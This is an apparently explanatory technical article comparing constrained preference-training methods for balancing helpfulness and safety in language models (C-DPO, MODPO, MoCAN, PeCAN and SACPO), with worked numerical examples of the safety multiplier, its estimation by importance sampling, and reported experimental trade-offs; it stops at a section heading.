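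Their other objection is that step 4 can make λ negative when the limit is loose. Suppose the limit in the running example is 1.5. The reward-only policy has an expected cost of 1.35 and already meets it, so the correct multiplier is zero. But without a floor at zero, the slack of 0.15 pushes λ down until the expected cost equals the limit, at λ ≈ −0.11. The combined score then rewards harm, and the unsafe answer's probability rises from 78% to 83%.

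C-DPO's selection rule would not catch the mistake. The policy at λ ≈ −0.11 has an expected reward of 1.80, against 1.74 for the correct one, and the rule compares rewards without subtracting the KL penalty. The objection is right, but the remedy is trivial:

λ_new = max(0, λ + α (average cost − limit)).

In the Llama 2 experiment λ stayed far from zero, so the missing floor can't have affected the results.

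Liu and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it depends on a reward model and a cost model, since avoiding such models is one of DPO's attractions. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) criticize the memory needed to train these two models and the policy. That criticism seems overstated for C-DPO, because the reward and cost models can be existing ones, they need not run while the policy trains, and the experiment fit on one processor.

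Errors in the scoring models are a more serious concern. If the cost model underrates some kind of harm, the new labels favor responses with that harm too often. The cost estimate in step 3 does not reveal the error because it comes from the same model.

The pairs also never change. *C2-DPO* (2026) shows that the DPO loss can be derived from a problem that limits drift only on the responses in the dataset.

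*C2-DPO* also proves that under that problem's optimal policy, the preferred and the rejected response both tend to lose probability, as often happens with DPO in practice. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, which have no labels. Step 3 samples from the policy itself, so it can detect that these responses are harmful, and λ then rises. But a higher λ only changes labels on the old pairs. With fixed winners, once the safer response wins every pair, raising λ further changes nothing, and if the policy is still above the limit, λ grows without bound.

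### MODPO, a relative with fixed weights

Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) also trains for a combined score, but it keeps the original preference labels and changes the loss. Zhou, Liu and colleagues designed it for developers who want a range of models with different priorities (*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, 2023). The developer chooses weights w_r for reward and w_c for cost, which sum to one, and MODPO optimizes the policy for w_r r − w_c c, with no limit on cost.

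For that policy, the formula from the first section gives

w_r r(x, y) − w_c c(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Solving for r and inserting the result into the Bradley-Terry model for helpfulness labels removes Z(x) again. Writing ρ(y) for log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), the loss for a pair is

−log σ( (β/w_r) (ρ(y_w) − ρ(y_l)) + (w_c/w_r) (c(x, y_w) − c(x, y_l)) ),

where y_w is the response that annotators found more helpful. Compared with the DPO loss, β is larger by a factor of 1/w_r, and there is an extra term for the difference in cost.

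With the extra term, labels that favor a harmful response can train a policy that avoids it. For example, equal weights give λ = w_c/w_r = 1, and setting β = 0.5 gives β/w_r = 1. Helpfulness labels favor A over B 73% of the time. The policy for λ = 1 has ρ(A) − ρ(B) = −2, so it has shifted strongly toward B. The cost difference adds 3, which brings the sum to 1, and σ(1) is 73%. The policy therefore fits the labels exactly, even though it prefers B.

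MODPO uses the human helpfulness labels directly, so it needs a cost model but no reward model, and the same cost model works for every choice of weights. Relative to r − λc, the KL penalty has strength β/w_r = β(1 + λ), so putting more weight on cost keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as in Safe RLHF.

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 BeaverTails pairs, training a separate model for each setting of the weights. The models traded off helpfulness and harmlessness at least as well as models trained by reinforcement learning on the same kind of weighted score, and they took about a third of the computation. To meet a limit on safety cost, a developer would still have to train models at several weights, measure their costs and choose one. C-DPO searches in the same way but has a rule for picking the next value to try.

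## Finding the safety multiplier by minimizing a one-variable function

C-DPO and MODPO both search for the right multiplier by training one model after another. Huang and colleagues show that a developer can find it before training anything. The dual function g(λ) is lowest at the correct multiplier, and it has an explicit formula that involves only the reward, the cost, the limit and the reference model. A single constraint has a single multiplier, so the search is over one number, however large the language model is.

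### The formula for the dual function

Let h(x, y) = limit − c(x, y) be the amount by which a response stays under the limit. Huang and colleagues define h as the safety score minus its required level, which is the same thing, since the safety score is the negative of the cost. The Lagrangian becomes

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y) + λ h(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and for a fixed λ the best policy is

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( (r(x, y) + λ h(x, y)) / β ) / Z_λ(x).

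This is the same policy as in the first section, because replacing −λc with λh multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z_λ(x).

To get the dual function, substitute this policy back into the Lagrangian. Taking logarithms gives

β log( π_λ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = r(x, y) + λ h(x, y) − β log Z_λ(x).

The KL penalty is the average of the left-hand side over the policy's responses. Subtracting it from the average of r + λh cancels both r and λh, and only β log Z_λ(x) remains. Since Z_λ(x) is the reference model's average of the exponential, the result is

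g(λ) = β E_x[ log E_{y∼π_ref} exp( (r(x, y) + λ h(x, y)) / β ) ].

The inner average is over the reference model's responses to one prompt, and the outer average is over prompts.

This step requires the sum Z(x), which DPO was designed to avoid. Here Z(x) is an average over the reference model's responses, so a developer can estimate it by sampling.

### Slope and curvature

For any fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ with slope E[h]. The dual function g(λ) is the height of the highest of these lines at each λ, so its slope never decreases as λ increases. This makes g convex, so a downhill search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

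The formula also gives the slope. When λ increases, each exponential changes at a rate of h/β times its current value, so

dg/dλ = E_x[ E_{π_ref}[ h exp((r + λh)/β) ] / E_{π_ref}[ exp((r + λh)/β) ] ].

The ratio is the average of h under π_λ, so the slope is the expected slack in the constraint, as in C-DPO. But computing the ratio requires only responses from the reference model, reweighted by their exponentials, without training π_λ.

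Differentiating once more gives the curvature,

d²g/dλ² = (1/β) E_x[ Var_{y∼π_λ}( c(x, y) ) ].

This is the variance of the cost (or, equivalently, of the safety score) divided by β. It is also the rate at which expected cost falls as λ rises. A change in λ therefore has the largest effect when β is small and the policy's probability is still split between safe and harmful answers to the same prompt. Differences in cost between prompts don't count toward the variance, because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives.

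*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* derives the same formulas and interprets the optimal λ as a shadow price for harm. This means that loosening the safety limit by a small amount raises the best achievable objective by about λ times that amount.

### The solution of the running example

With β = 1 and a limit of zero, h is −2 for A and 1 for B and C. The dual function is

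g(λ) = log( 0.5 e^(2−2λ) + 0.3 e^(1+λ) + 0.2 e^λ ).

| λ | g(λ) | Slope | Curvature | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.55 | −1.35 | 1.52 | 0.784, 0.173, 0.042 |
| 0.66 | 1.08 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.333, 0.535, 0.131 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.54 | 1.17 | 0.153, 0.680, 0.167 |

The slope is zero when A has probability 1/3, which means that its exponential term is half the sum of the other two:

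0.5 e^(2−2λ) = ½ (0.3e + 0.2) e^λ.

Solving for λ gives e^(3λ) ≈ 7.28 and λ ≈ 0.66.

The middle row also confirms strong duality. The policy's expected reward is 1.20 and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.12, so its objective is 1.08, the same as the minimum of g. Loosening the limit from 0 to 0.1 would raise the objective by 0.064, close to the shadow price estimate of 0.066.

This policy is exactly optimal, but a third of its responses are still unsafe. To bring A down to 10%, a developer would have to set the limit at −0.7, which would raise the multiplier to 1.16 and lower the expected reward to 0.92.

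### Searching for the minimum

Huang and colleagues minimize g by projected gradient descent. Their update for λ is the same as C-DPO's, except that it also sets negative values to zero, which is the projection step.

The search's speed of convergence depends on two properties of the function's curvature. Smoothness means the curvature never exceeds some number M, so a step size of 1/M never overshoots the minimum. Local strong convexity means the curvature stays above some number m > 0 near the minimum, so the size of the slope there is at least m times the distance to the minimum. Once λ is in that region, each step multiplies the squared distance to the minimum by at most 1 − m/M.

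The curvature in the example is 9p(1 − p), where p is the probability of A. This curvature is at most 2.25, so a step size of 1/2.25 ≈ 0.44 is safe. Starting from zero, λ moves to 0.601, 0.656 and 0.661 in its first three steps. C-DPO's loop, with its smaller step size, took nine rounds to come within 0.01 of the solution.

The function g is strongly convex only locally because its curvature approaches zero as λ grows. When λ is very large, the policy almost never answers A, so its cost hardly varies and g is nearly a straight line.

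Huang and colleagues bound the curvature above by G/β, where G is the largest size of the safety score. The bound should be G²/β, since a variance is in squared units. In the example, G is 2, and the curvature of 2.25 exceeds G/β = 2 but stays below G²/β = 4. Their proof uses a step of β/G, which can be too large when scores are large, but the argument still works with a suitably smaller step.

Positive curvature also guarantees that only one multiplier minimizes g. The guarantee fails if all responses to each prompt have the same cost, because then no reweighting can change the expected cost.

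*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses binary search instead. Because the slope only increases with λ, its sign at the midpoint of an interval shows which half contains the minimum. Ten halvings of the interval from 0 to 1 locate λ to within 0.001. The search needs an upper bound on λ because the function may have no finite minimum. With a limit of −1 in the running example, every policy that gives A any probability is over the limit, so the slope stays negative and λ grows without bound. Strict feasibility rules this out for the true dual function, but a function estimated from a sample can behave this way if the sample contains too few safe responses.

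### Several constraints

A developer may want separate limits on, say, violence and privacy violations. Each limit j then has its own slack h_j and multiplier λ_j, and the exponent in g becomes (r + λ₁h₁ + … + λ_m h_m)/β. The slope along λ_j is the expected slack in constraint j. The curvature becomes a matrix, the covariance of the safety scores divided by β. If two kinds of harm tend to occur in the same responses, raising one multiplier also lowers the other kind of harm, and the search accounts for this.

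The multipliers are unique unless some weighted combination of the safety scores is the same for every response to a given prompt. For example, if a developer enters the same constraint twice, only the sum of its two multipliers matters. Huang and colleagues tested only a single constraint because they lacked suitable datasets.

### Estimating the function from stored responses

For a real language model, samples have to replace the exact averages. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and drew 128 responses to each from their reference model, a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. They scored all 128,000 responses with the public reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. For a trial value of λ, response i to a prompt gets the weight

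w_i = exp( (r_i + λh_i)/β ) / Σ_j exp( (r_j + λh_j)/β ).

The weighted average Σ_i w_i c_i estimates the expected cost of π_λ on that prompt, and averaging over prompts gives the slope. Ten stored responses from the running example might be five copies of A, three of B and two of C. At λ = 0 the copies of A have a total weight of 0.784. At λ = 0.66 their total weight is one third, as it should be.

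Liu and colleagues generated 60,000 responses over the 15 rounds of C-DPO and trained a model in every round. Huang and colleagues generated about twice as many responses but needed no training to find λ. The stored scores can also be reused for any other limit or β. They chose eight values for the required improvement in safety over the reference model and found these multipliers:

| Required improvement | λ |
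|---|---|
| −1.4 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 1.2 | 0.50 |
| 2.8 | 0.75 |
| 3.5 | 0.90 |
| 4.2 | 1.13 |
| 4.5 | 1.25 |
| 5.4 | 2.00 |

Limiting the loss of safety to 1.4 points requires a positive multiplier λ, so reward-only training must make this model less safe. As λ grows, further increases improve safety less. Raising λ from 0.50 to 0.75 gains 1.6 points, but raising it from 1.25 to 2.00 gains only 0.9.

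Huang and colleagues also varied the amount of data used to estimate λ. With 128 responses per prompt, the estimate stabilized with around 600 prompts, at least for reasonably large improvements. With 1,000 prompts but fewer than about 100 responses to each, the estimate tended to be too high, especially for strict constraints. They conclude that the number of responses per prompt matters more than the number of prompts.

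In the running example, a single stored response per prompt always has a weight of one, so the estimated cost stays at the reference model's 0.5 whatever λ is, and the search increases λ without end. With many prompts, the estimated λ settles at 1.03 for two responses per prompt and 0.77 for four, compared with the correct 0.66. Having few responses per prompt pulls the estimated policy toward the reference model, because reweighting can't favor a safe response that the sample lacks. Adding prompts averages out the random error but doesn't remove this bias.

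An estimate of the multiplier that is too high at least errs on the side of safety. But the estimate can also be too low when the reference model meets the limit and reward-only training would break it. If the limit in the example is 1, the correct multiplier is 0.20. With two responses per prompt, the estimated cost at λ = 0 is 0.94, so the search stops at zero, and the resulting policy has an expected cost of 1.35, above the limit. The requirement of −1.4 in the table is another such case.

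A preference dataset with two responses per prompt is therefore poorly suited to estimating λ. Its responses may also come from models other than the reference model, which would make the weights wrong. The developer has to generate a larger sample from the reference model, but only once, before training.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* warns that λ may be wrong if it is computed on prompts that differ from those the model sees in use. Its method, LARA, estimates λ in the same way but leaves the model frozen. For each new prompt, it samples several responses and returns the one with the highest r − λc. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) also solves a dual problem while the model is answering, and describes projected gradient descent as too computationally demanding at that stage.

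### When a few responses dominate the average

The exponential makes the estimate unreliable when β is small. Huang and colleagues used β = 0.1 for MoCAN, their training method based on reward and cost models. At that value, a response that scores one point higher than another in r + λh gets e^10 ≈ 22,000 times as much weight. A large λ has a similar effect because it magnifies differences in cost. The weighted average over 128 responses may then depend on only one or two of them.

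This is a known problem in importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution from samples of another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions about exp(KL) samples are needed, where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the sampled one. With fewer samples, the estimate of a normalizing constant such as Z_λ(x) is usually too low. In the running example, the divergence at the solution is 0.12, so exp(KL) is only about 1.1. By the same rule, 128 responses are enough for a divergence of up to about log 128 ≈ 4.9.

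Whether a real model's divergence stays below 4.9 depends on how much the combined scores vary between responses to the same prompt. If the scores followed a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the divergence would be s²/(2β²). At β = 0.1 and s = 0.3, this is 4.5, and about 90 responses would be enough. At s = 1, it is 50, and the required number of responses has 22 digits. Real scores are bounded, so the true divergence is probably lower, but a standard deviation of 1 is small for these scoring models.

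The multipliers in the table suggest that the weights were concentrated. Between λ = 0.50 and λ = 0.75, the predicted safety rises by 6.5 points per unit of λ. Multiplying this rate, which is the curvature, by β gives a variance of 0.65. After reweighting, the responses to a typical prompt therefore differ in safety by only about 0.8 points, while individual safety scores in the sample range from roughly −20 to 20. Most of the weight is probably on a few responses per prompt. If so, the estimated λ is better suited to a policy that picks the best of 128 responses than to the ideal π_λ. Even so, the models that Huang and colleagues trained with these multipliers came close to the predicted safety, possibly because training also stops well short of the ideal policy.

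Responses missing from the sample are a more serious problem. Suppose β is 0.1 in the running example, and the reference model also has a one-in-10,000 chance of giving an answer D, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 2. A sample of 128 responses misses D 99% of the time, and without D the search returns λ ≈ 0.37. At that multiplier, the ideal policy gives D 59% of the time and A 14% of the time, so its expected cost is 1.19, not the estimated zero. A model trained with DPO on stored pairs might never learn to give D either, and then the error would do no harm, but the error can't be detected from the estimate.

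The usual error bars don't help, because they come from the same sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the estimated variance can look small long before the estimate is accurate, because the rare responses with very large weights haven't yet appeared. They propose measuring the largest share of the total weight held by any one response, and trusting the estimate only if this share is on average below a threshold such as 1%. This standard is hard to meet with 128 responses, since even equal weights give each response 0.8%. In the running example, with β = 1, the largest share would be 1.4%. The check can also fail if the decisive response is so rare that the sample doesn't contain it, as with D.

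*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests two remedies, a larger sample or a smaller divergence between the two distributions. According to *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), once the sample size exceeds the exp(KL) threshold, the error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many responses. A larger β reduces the divergence, but it also changes the problem by requiring the trained model to stay closer to the reference model.

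## Training once with a precomputed safety multiplier

With λ computed in advance, the constrained problem becomes ordinary preference training with r − λc as the score, and in theory a single DPO run solves it. Huang and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea. MoCAN takes its scores from existing reward and cost models. PeCAN needs only human preferences and gets its scores from two language models that it trains first.

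### MoCAN

MoCAN (model-based constrained alignment via dualization) has three steps:

1. Sample responses from the reference model and score them with the reward and cost models.
2. Find the λ that minimizes the dual function on these scores.
3. Relabel the training pairs with this λ and run DPO on them, as in one round of C-DPO.

The training pairs can come from the reference model or from an existing dataset.

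In the running example, exact training at λ = 0.66 would meet the limit of zero. A real network may end up above or below it, so *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) returns to alternating updates of policy and multiplier.

### PeCAN

PeCAN (preference-based constrained alignment via dualization) starts by running DPO twice on the same pairs, once with the helpfulness labels and once with the safety labels. Call the resulting models π_r and π_s. If both runs reach their optimum, the DPO formula gives the scores behind the labels:

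r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z_r(x)

−c(x, y) = β log( π_s(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z_s(x)

A response is helpful, by this measure, if helpfulness training made it more likely, and safe if safety training did. Write ρ_r and ρ_s for the two log ratios. In the running example, with β = 1, they are:

| Response | Reference | Helpfulness model | Safety model | ρ_r | ρ_s |
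|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: helpful, unsafe | 0.5 | 0.784 | 0.047 | 0.45 | −2.36 |
| B: helpful, safe | 0.3 | 0.173 | 0.572 | −0.55 | 0.64 |
| C: refusal | 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.381 | −1.55 | 0.64 |

The gap in ρ_s between B and A is 3, the same as the gap in their costs. The individual ρ_s values are off by log Z_s, which PeCAN can't compute without knowing the costs. This offset doesn't affect the final labels, because log Z_r(x) and log Z_s(x) cancel within each pair, as in DPO. PeCAN can therefore draw its labels from the score β(ρ_r + λρ_s).

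The constants also have to disappear from the dual function, and there the safety limit matters. With a required improvement of b over the reference model, the slack h is the response's safety score, minus the reference model's average safety score, minus b. The average of ρ_s over the reference model's responses is

E_ref[ log( π_s / π_ref ) ] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_s).

Call this divergence d. Substituting the formula for −c gives

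h/β = ρ_s(x, y) + d − b/β + log Z_s(x) − E_x[ log Z_s(x) ].

The dual function averages exp(ρ_r + log Z_r(x) + λh/β) over responses, takes the logarithm, and then averages over prompts. The Z terms are the same for every response to a prompt, so they factor out of the inner average, and the logarithm turns them into a sum. Averaging over prompts then makes log Z_s(x) − E_x[log Z_s(x)] vanish. What is left of log Z_r(x) doesn't depend on λ, so it can't move the minimum. PeCAN therefore minimizes

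E_x[ log E_{y∼π_ref} exp( ρ_r(x, y) + λ ρ_s(x, y) ) ] + λ(d − b/β)

over λ ≥ 0. Every quantity here is either a log-probability or a number the developer chose.

The divergence d sets the baseline for measuring the safety improvement. It runs from the reference model to the safety-trained model, the opposite direction to the KL penalty, so the developer can estimate it by averaging −ρ_s over stored reference responses. In the example, d is 0.86. An improvement of b = 0.5 then requires an average ρ_s of at least 0.5 − 0.86 = −0.36, which correctly allows A one time in three. Without d, the required average would be 0.5, which would allow A only 5% of the time.

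An absolute limit on cost would leave an extra term that multiplies E_x[log Z_s(x)] by λ. PeCAN can't compute this term, so it works only with limits relative to the reference model.

The preliminary models can also have their own KL strengths, β_r and β_s, as long as the developer knows them. The log ratios in the dual function are then multiplied by β_r/β and β_s/β. This lets a developer reuse existing models.

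### Computation

Huang and colleagues trained each model in about 15 hours on a single 48 GB A6000 graphics processor, using LoRA, three passes through the data and 16 pairs per step. An earlier online method for constrained RLHF took 20 hours per run on the more powerful A100. The Safe RLHF paper does not give a running time, but Huang and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours. They conclude from these comparisons that their methods cut running time by at least 25%.

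That figure fits MoCAN better than PeCAN. PeCAN's two preliminary runs use the same settings as the final one, so they probably take about as long:

| | MoCAN | PeCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Models needed at the start | Reference, reward, cost | Reference |
| DPO runs for the first limit | 1 | 3 |
| DPO runs for each further limit | 1 | 1 |
| Approximate hours for one limit | 15 | 45 |
| Approximate hours for eight limits | 120 | 150 |

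The hours exclude the time spent sampling and scoring the responses used to find λ. MoCAN's hours also exclude training the reward and cost models, which must be trained beforehand. With several safety criteria, PeCAN needs one preliminary model per criterion plus one for helpfulness, and MoCAN needs the same number of scoring models.

Memory is less of a concern, because both methods can store their scores before the final run. MoCAN can load its reward and cost models one at a time, and PeCAN can do the same with its preliminary models. The final run needs only the policy and the reference model. With LoRA, the two models can share one copy of the original weights, since switching off the small added matrices recovers the reference model.

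### The trade-off between helpfulness and safety

Huang and colleagues used MoCAN to train the Alpaca model at each of the eight multipliers they had computed. They scored two responses to every distinct test prompt with the Safe RLHF reward and cost models. These models had also supplied the training labels, as in the C-DPO experiment. Average safety went from about 1.2 points below the reference model's at λ = 0.10 to about 5.2 points above it at λ = 2.0, and helpfulness tended to fall as λ rose.

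GPT-4-turbo provided a more independent check by comparing each model's answers with the reference model's, using red-teaming prompts from Safe RLHF for safety and ordinary requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark for helpfulness. Larger multipliers again increased safety and reduced helpfulness for both algorithms. At any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN had the highest safety win rate of all the methods tested, including DPO on helpfulness labels alone and on safety labels alone. Those two DPO models are weak baselines for balancing safety and helpfulness, since each ignores one of the two.

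The safety win rate also partly measures helpfulness. The instructions to GPT-4-turbo list 14 kinds of harm, but they begin with a request to evaluate "helpfulness and quality". Under these instructions, responses that are already safe should also provide more helpful information. A bare refusal might therefore lose to a safe answer with more content.

PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN in these comparisons. Huang and colleagues tried it with final β values of 0.1 and 0.025, always with preliminary models trained at 0.1. The sample answers suggest that the lower value can make the text ungrammatical. At β = 0.025 and λ = 3.2, PeCAN answered a user who wanted to punch a colleague with "I don against advise to try and resolve this disagreement without physical violence". Safety-only DPO at β = 0.01 also produced garbled sentences. A weak KL penalty is the likely cause, though there are too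 few samples to tell how common the problem is.

A later test on a different model ranked the two algorithms differently on safety. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applied both to Llama3-8B-Instruct and measured how often harmful prompts succeeded. PeCAN had the lower success rate on six of seven benchmarks. On three of the seven, the difference was within the variation between runs, but on SORRY-Bench the rates were 13% for PeCAN and 36% for MoCAN. Safety-only DPO matched or beat MoCAN on all seven.

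Attack success rates measure safety but not helpfulness, and PeCAN could have scored better here simply because its multiplier had a stronger effect. The result therefore doesn't overturn the comparison on Alpaca, but it does make it doubtful that MoCAN is the better method in general. Llama3-8B-Instruct was also fairly safe before training, with an attack success rate of 34% on SORRY-Bench, and MoCAN barely changed the model.

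### Errors in the preliminary models

Huang and colleagues attribute PeCAN's gap mainly to its preliminary models. They compared human labels on the test set with preferences predicted from the scoring models and from the DPO models' log ratios. The scoring models were better calibrated overall. For example, when they implied a 70% chance that people would prefer a response, people preferred it closer to 70% of the time. Huang and colleagues add in their conference poster that PeCAN performs similarly if the preliminary models are accurate. Their explanation is plausible, but the two methods also differ in data, because the scoring models came from Safe RLHF, which used a much larger dataset.

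Calibration matters because PeCAN uses the size of each score gap as well as its sign. The running example shows what happens when the sizes are wrong and the required improvement is 0.5:

| Log ratios | Computed λ | Probability of A | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.66 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Safety twice too large | 0.27 | 0.417 | 0.25 |
| Safety half as large as they should be | 1.93 | 0.167 | −0.50 |
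| Helpfulness twice too large | 1.04 | 0.333 | 0 |

If the safety log ratios are twice as large as they should be, an improvement of 0.25 looks like 0.5, and the search stops at a multiplier that is too small, λ = 0.27. Computing the labels then multiplies λ by the same inflated log ratios, which makes the effective multiplier 0.54. This corrects part of the error, but the policy still doesn't meet the limit.

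Errors in the helpfulness scores are less dangerous. They also change λ, but the search adjusts λ until the safety requirement holds, so the final policy still meets the limit if the safety scores are right. However, the errors distort how the policy divides probability among responses. In the last row, the refusal's probability drops from 13% to 6%, and B's rises by the same amount.

DPO can easily get the scale of the log ratios wrong because, as with C-DPO's fixed winners, their size depends partly on how long training runs. The nominal β of a preliminary model may therefore be a poor guide to its true scale. A smaller final β amplifies the error, since going from 0.1 in the preliminary runs to 0.025 in the final one multiplies every log ratio in the dual function by four.

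PeCAN also applies the log ratios to different text in its two steps. It computes λ on fresh responses from the reference model, but it draws the final labels for the dataset's own pairs, which the preliminary models have already seen in training. The score gaps are probably larger on those pairs. Suppose that in the example both log ratios are accurate on fresh responses but twice as large as they should be on the training pairs. Then λ is still correct at 0.66, but the labels favor the response with the higher combined score too often, and A's probability falls to 18%. The error makes the policy safer in this example, but it would make the policy less safe under a looser limit, where A has the highest combined score.

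Independent evidence suggests that log ratios transfer poorly to new wording. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that the scores implied by DPO models consistently did worse than those of dedicated reward models, in tests on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model on the same preferences, starting from the same six language models. The dedicated models were more accurate on held-out responses and on paraphrased or translated responses. On mathematics and code, which neither kind had trained on, the log ratios did as well or better.

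They say this happens because a log ratio depends heavily on the exact words. Raising the score of one response can leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. A dedicated reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which is often similar for two texts with the same meaning.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model doesn't have to be able to write good answers for its probabilities to identify them. In one experiment, a model's log ratios identified valid round trips through a graph with 99% accuracy, although the model could not generate a single valid one. PeCAN's safety model may therefore score responses accurately even if its own answers are poor.

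Log ratios are also sensitive to stray text and to special tokens, such as the one that ends a response. Huang and colleagues used a standard library's safeguards to limit the effect on the labels. Stray text could also distort d. If a few reference responses have extremely low ρ_s for reasons unrelated to safety, d rises because the reweighted policy appears safer merely by avoiding them, and the computed λ is too low.

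Errors in the safety scores don't cancel out even if they average to zero, because the dual function gives more weight to responses whose safety the scores exaggerate. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the predicted improvement is too high by λs²/β. With λ = 1, β = 0.1 and s = 0.2, it is too high by 0.4 points. MoCAN's scoring models can cause the same problem.

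Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how far such errors can push the ideal policy below the required safety improvement. With high probability, the shortfall is at most

ε (1 + √M) / √2,

where ε is the root-mean-square error in the safety gap between two reference responses, and M is the reference model's average of (π/π_ref)². The further the policy moves from the reference model, the larger M becomes, and the more a given scoring error can matter. The bound is loose. When the safety log ratios in the example are twice too large, it allows a shortfall of 3.1, and the actual one is 0.25.

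A second bound covers the loss in the objective (reward minus KL penalty), and the only error it includes is the error in the helpfulness scores. This bound can't hold in general, because its proof assumes that the true optimal policy still meets the safety limit when safety is measured with the faulty scores. When the safety log ratios are half as large as they should be, that policy no longer meets the limit, and the objective falls from 1.08 to 0.68 even though the helpfulness scores are exact.

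## Training for helpfulness first and for safety second

In SACPO (stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimization), Wachi and colleagues train the reference model for helpfulness and then train the resulting model for safety. With the right multiplier and exact training, the final model solves the constrained problem. PeCAN instead trains one model on helpfulness labels and another on safety labels, and uses them only to relabel the data for a third run.

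### Why two steps are enough

The best policy at multiplier λ is the reference model reweighted by exp((r − λc)/β). Since exp(a + b) = exp(a) exp(b), the weight splits into a factor for reward and a factor for cost. The reference model times the reward factor is the helpfulness-trained policy π_r, apart from normalization, so

π_λ(y | x) = π_r(y | x) exp( −c(x, y) / (β/λ) ) / Y(x),

where Y(x) makes the probabilities sum to one.

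This is the DPO formula for the optimal policy, with π_r as the reference model, −c as the score and β/λ as the strength of the KL penalty. The second step therefore maximizes safety while penalizing the policy for moving away from the helpful model. The penalty is weak when λ is large. As λ approaches zero, it grows without limit and the policy stays at π_r.

Solving for −c and subtracting within a pair removes Y(x), as before. If y_s is the safer response and y_h the more harmful one, the loss is

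−log σ( (β/λ) log( π_θ(y_s | x) / π_r(y_s | x) ) − (β/λ) log( π_θ(y_h | x) / π_r(y_h | x) ) ).

The labels are ordinary safety preferences, so SACPO doesn't need labels for the combined score. The multiplier appears only in the strength of the KL penalty.

In the running example with λ = 0.66, the second step works out as follows:

| Response | After helpfulness step | exp(−λc/β) | Product | After safety step |
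|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: helpful, unsafe | 0.784 | 0.27 | 0.209 | 0.333 |
| B: helpful, safe | 0.173 | 1.94 | 0.336 | 0.535 |
| C: refusal | 0.042 | 1.94 | 0.082 | 0.131 |

The products sum to 0.627. Dividing each product by this sum gives the last column, which is the same policy that minimizing the dual function produced.

The loss in the second run must use the helpful model as its reference, even if training already starts from that model. If the loss uses the original reference model instead, the optimum is a safety-only policy, wherever training starts. In the example, that policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.121, 0.528 and 0.352, and its expected reward is 0.77, compared with 1.20 for the correct solution.

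The split into two steps also depends on the kind of KL penalty. All the methods so far penalize the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), whose optimal policy is an exponential reweighting of π_ref. Wachi and colleagues note that their result holds only for this divergence. With the forward divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π), for instance, the best policy for a score s is β π_ref / (μ − s), where μ is a normalizing constant, and applying this formula once for each score doesn't give the same policy as applying it to the combined score. At λ = 1 in the example, training on the combined score with this penalty gives B 66% of the time and C 14%, while training in two steps gives B 55% and C 23%.

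### What the separation allows

Because the helpfulness and safety steps have separate losses, they can use separate datasets. Wachi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, then on the harmlessness part. The helpfulness step made the model much less harmless than the supervised model it started from. The safety step recovered a large amount of harmlessness and slightly reduced helpfulness. The results were similar for Pythia-6.9B, which has a different architecture and was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, except that the safety step slightly increased helpfulness.

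A developer can also test the model between steps and repeat only the step that went wrong. A new safety limit requires only a new safety step. In the main experiments, each step took about an hour on a workstation with eight A100 processors. With several safety criteria, the developer adds one step per criterion, because the exponential factors multiply.

Many open models have already gone through preference training, which can serve as the first step, and SACPO justifies adding a safety step to them. The developer usually doesn't know which β that training effectively used, and so can't determine λ. This matters little for the safety training, because its loss needs only the ratio β/λ.

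### The multiplier is still missing

SACPO has no procedure for computing λ, which Wachi and colleagues call an unresolved issue. They advise against updating λ in a loop, the method C-DPO uses, because it requires repeated training and the evaluations are noisy. In their experiments, they tried several values of β/λ and reported the resulting trade-offs, without setting a numerical limit on cost.

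The one-variable method of Huang and colleagues could set the KL strength for the safety step. Once π_r exists, a developer can sample its responses, weight each by exp(−κc), and raise κ from zero until the weighted average cost meets the limit. The KL strength is then 1/κ. This follows from the factorization, with κ = λ/β, and needs a cost model but no reward model. In the example, κ is 0.66. The estimate has the same weaknesses as before when a few responses dominate the average. Du and colleagues instead update λ around the two steps.

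### How the strength of the safety step changes the model

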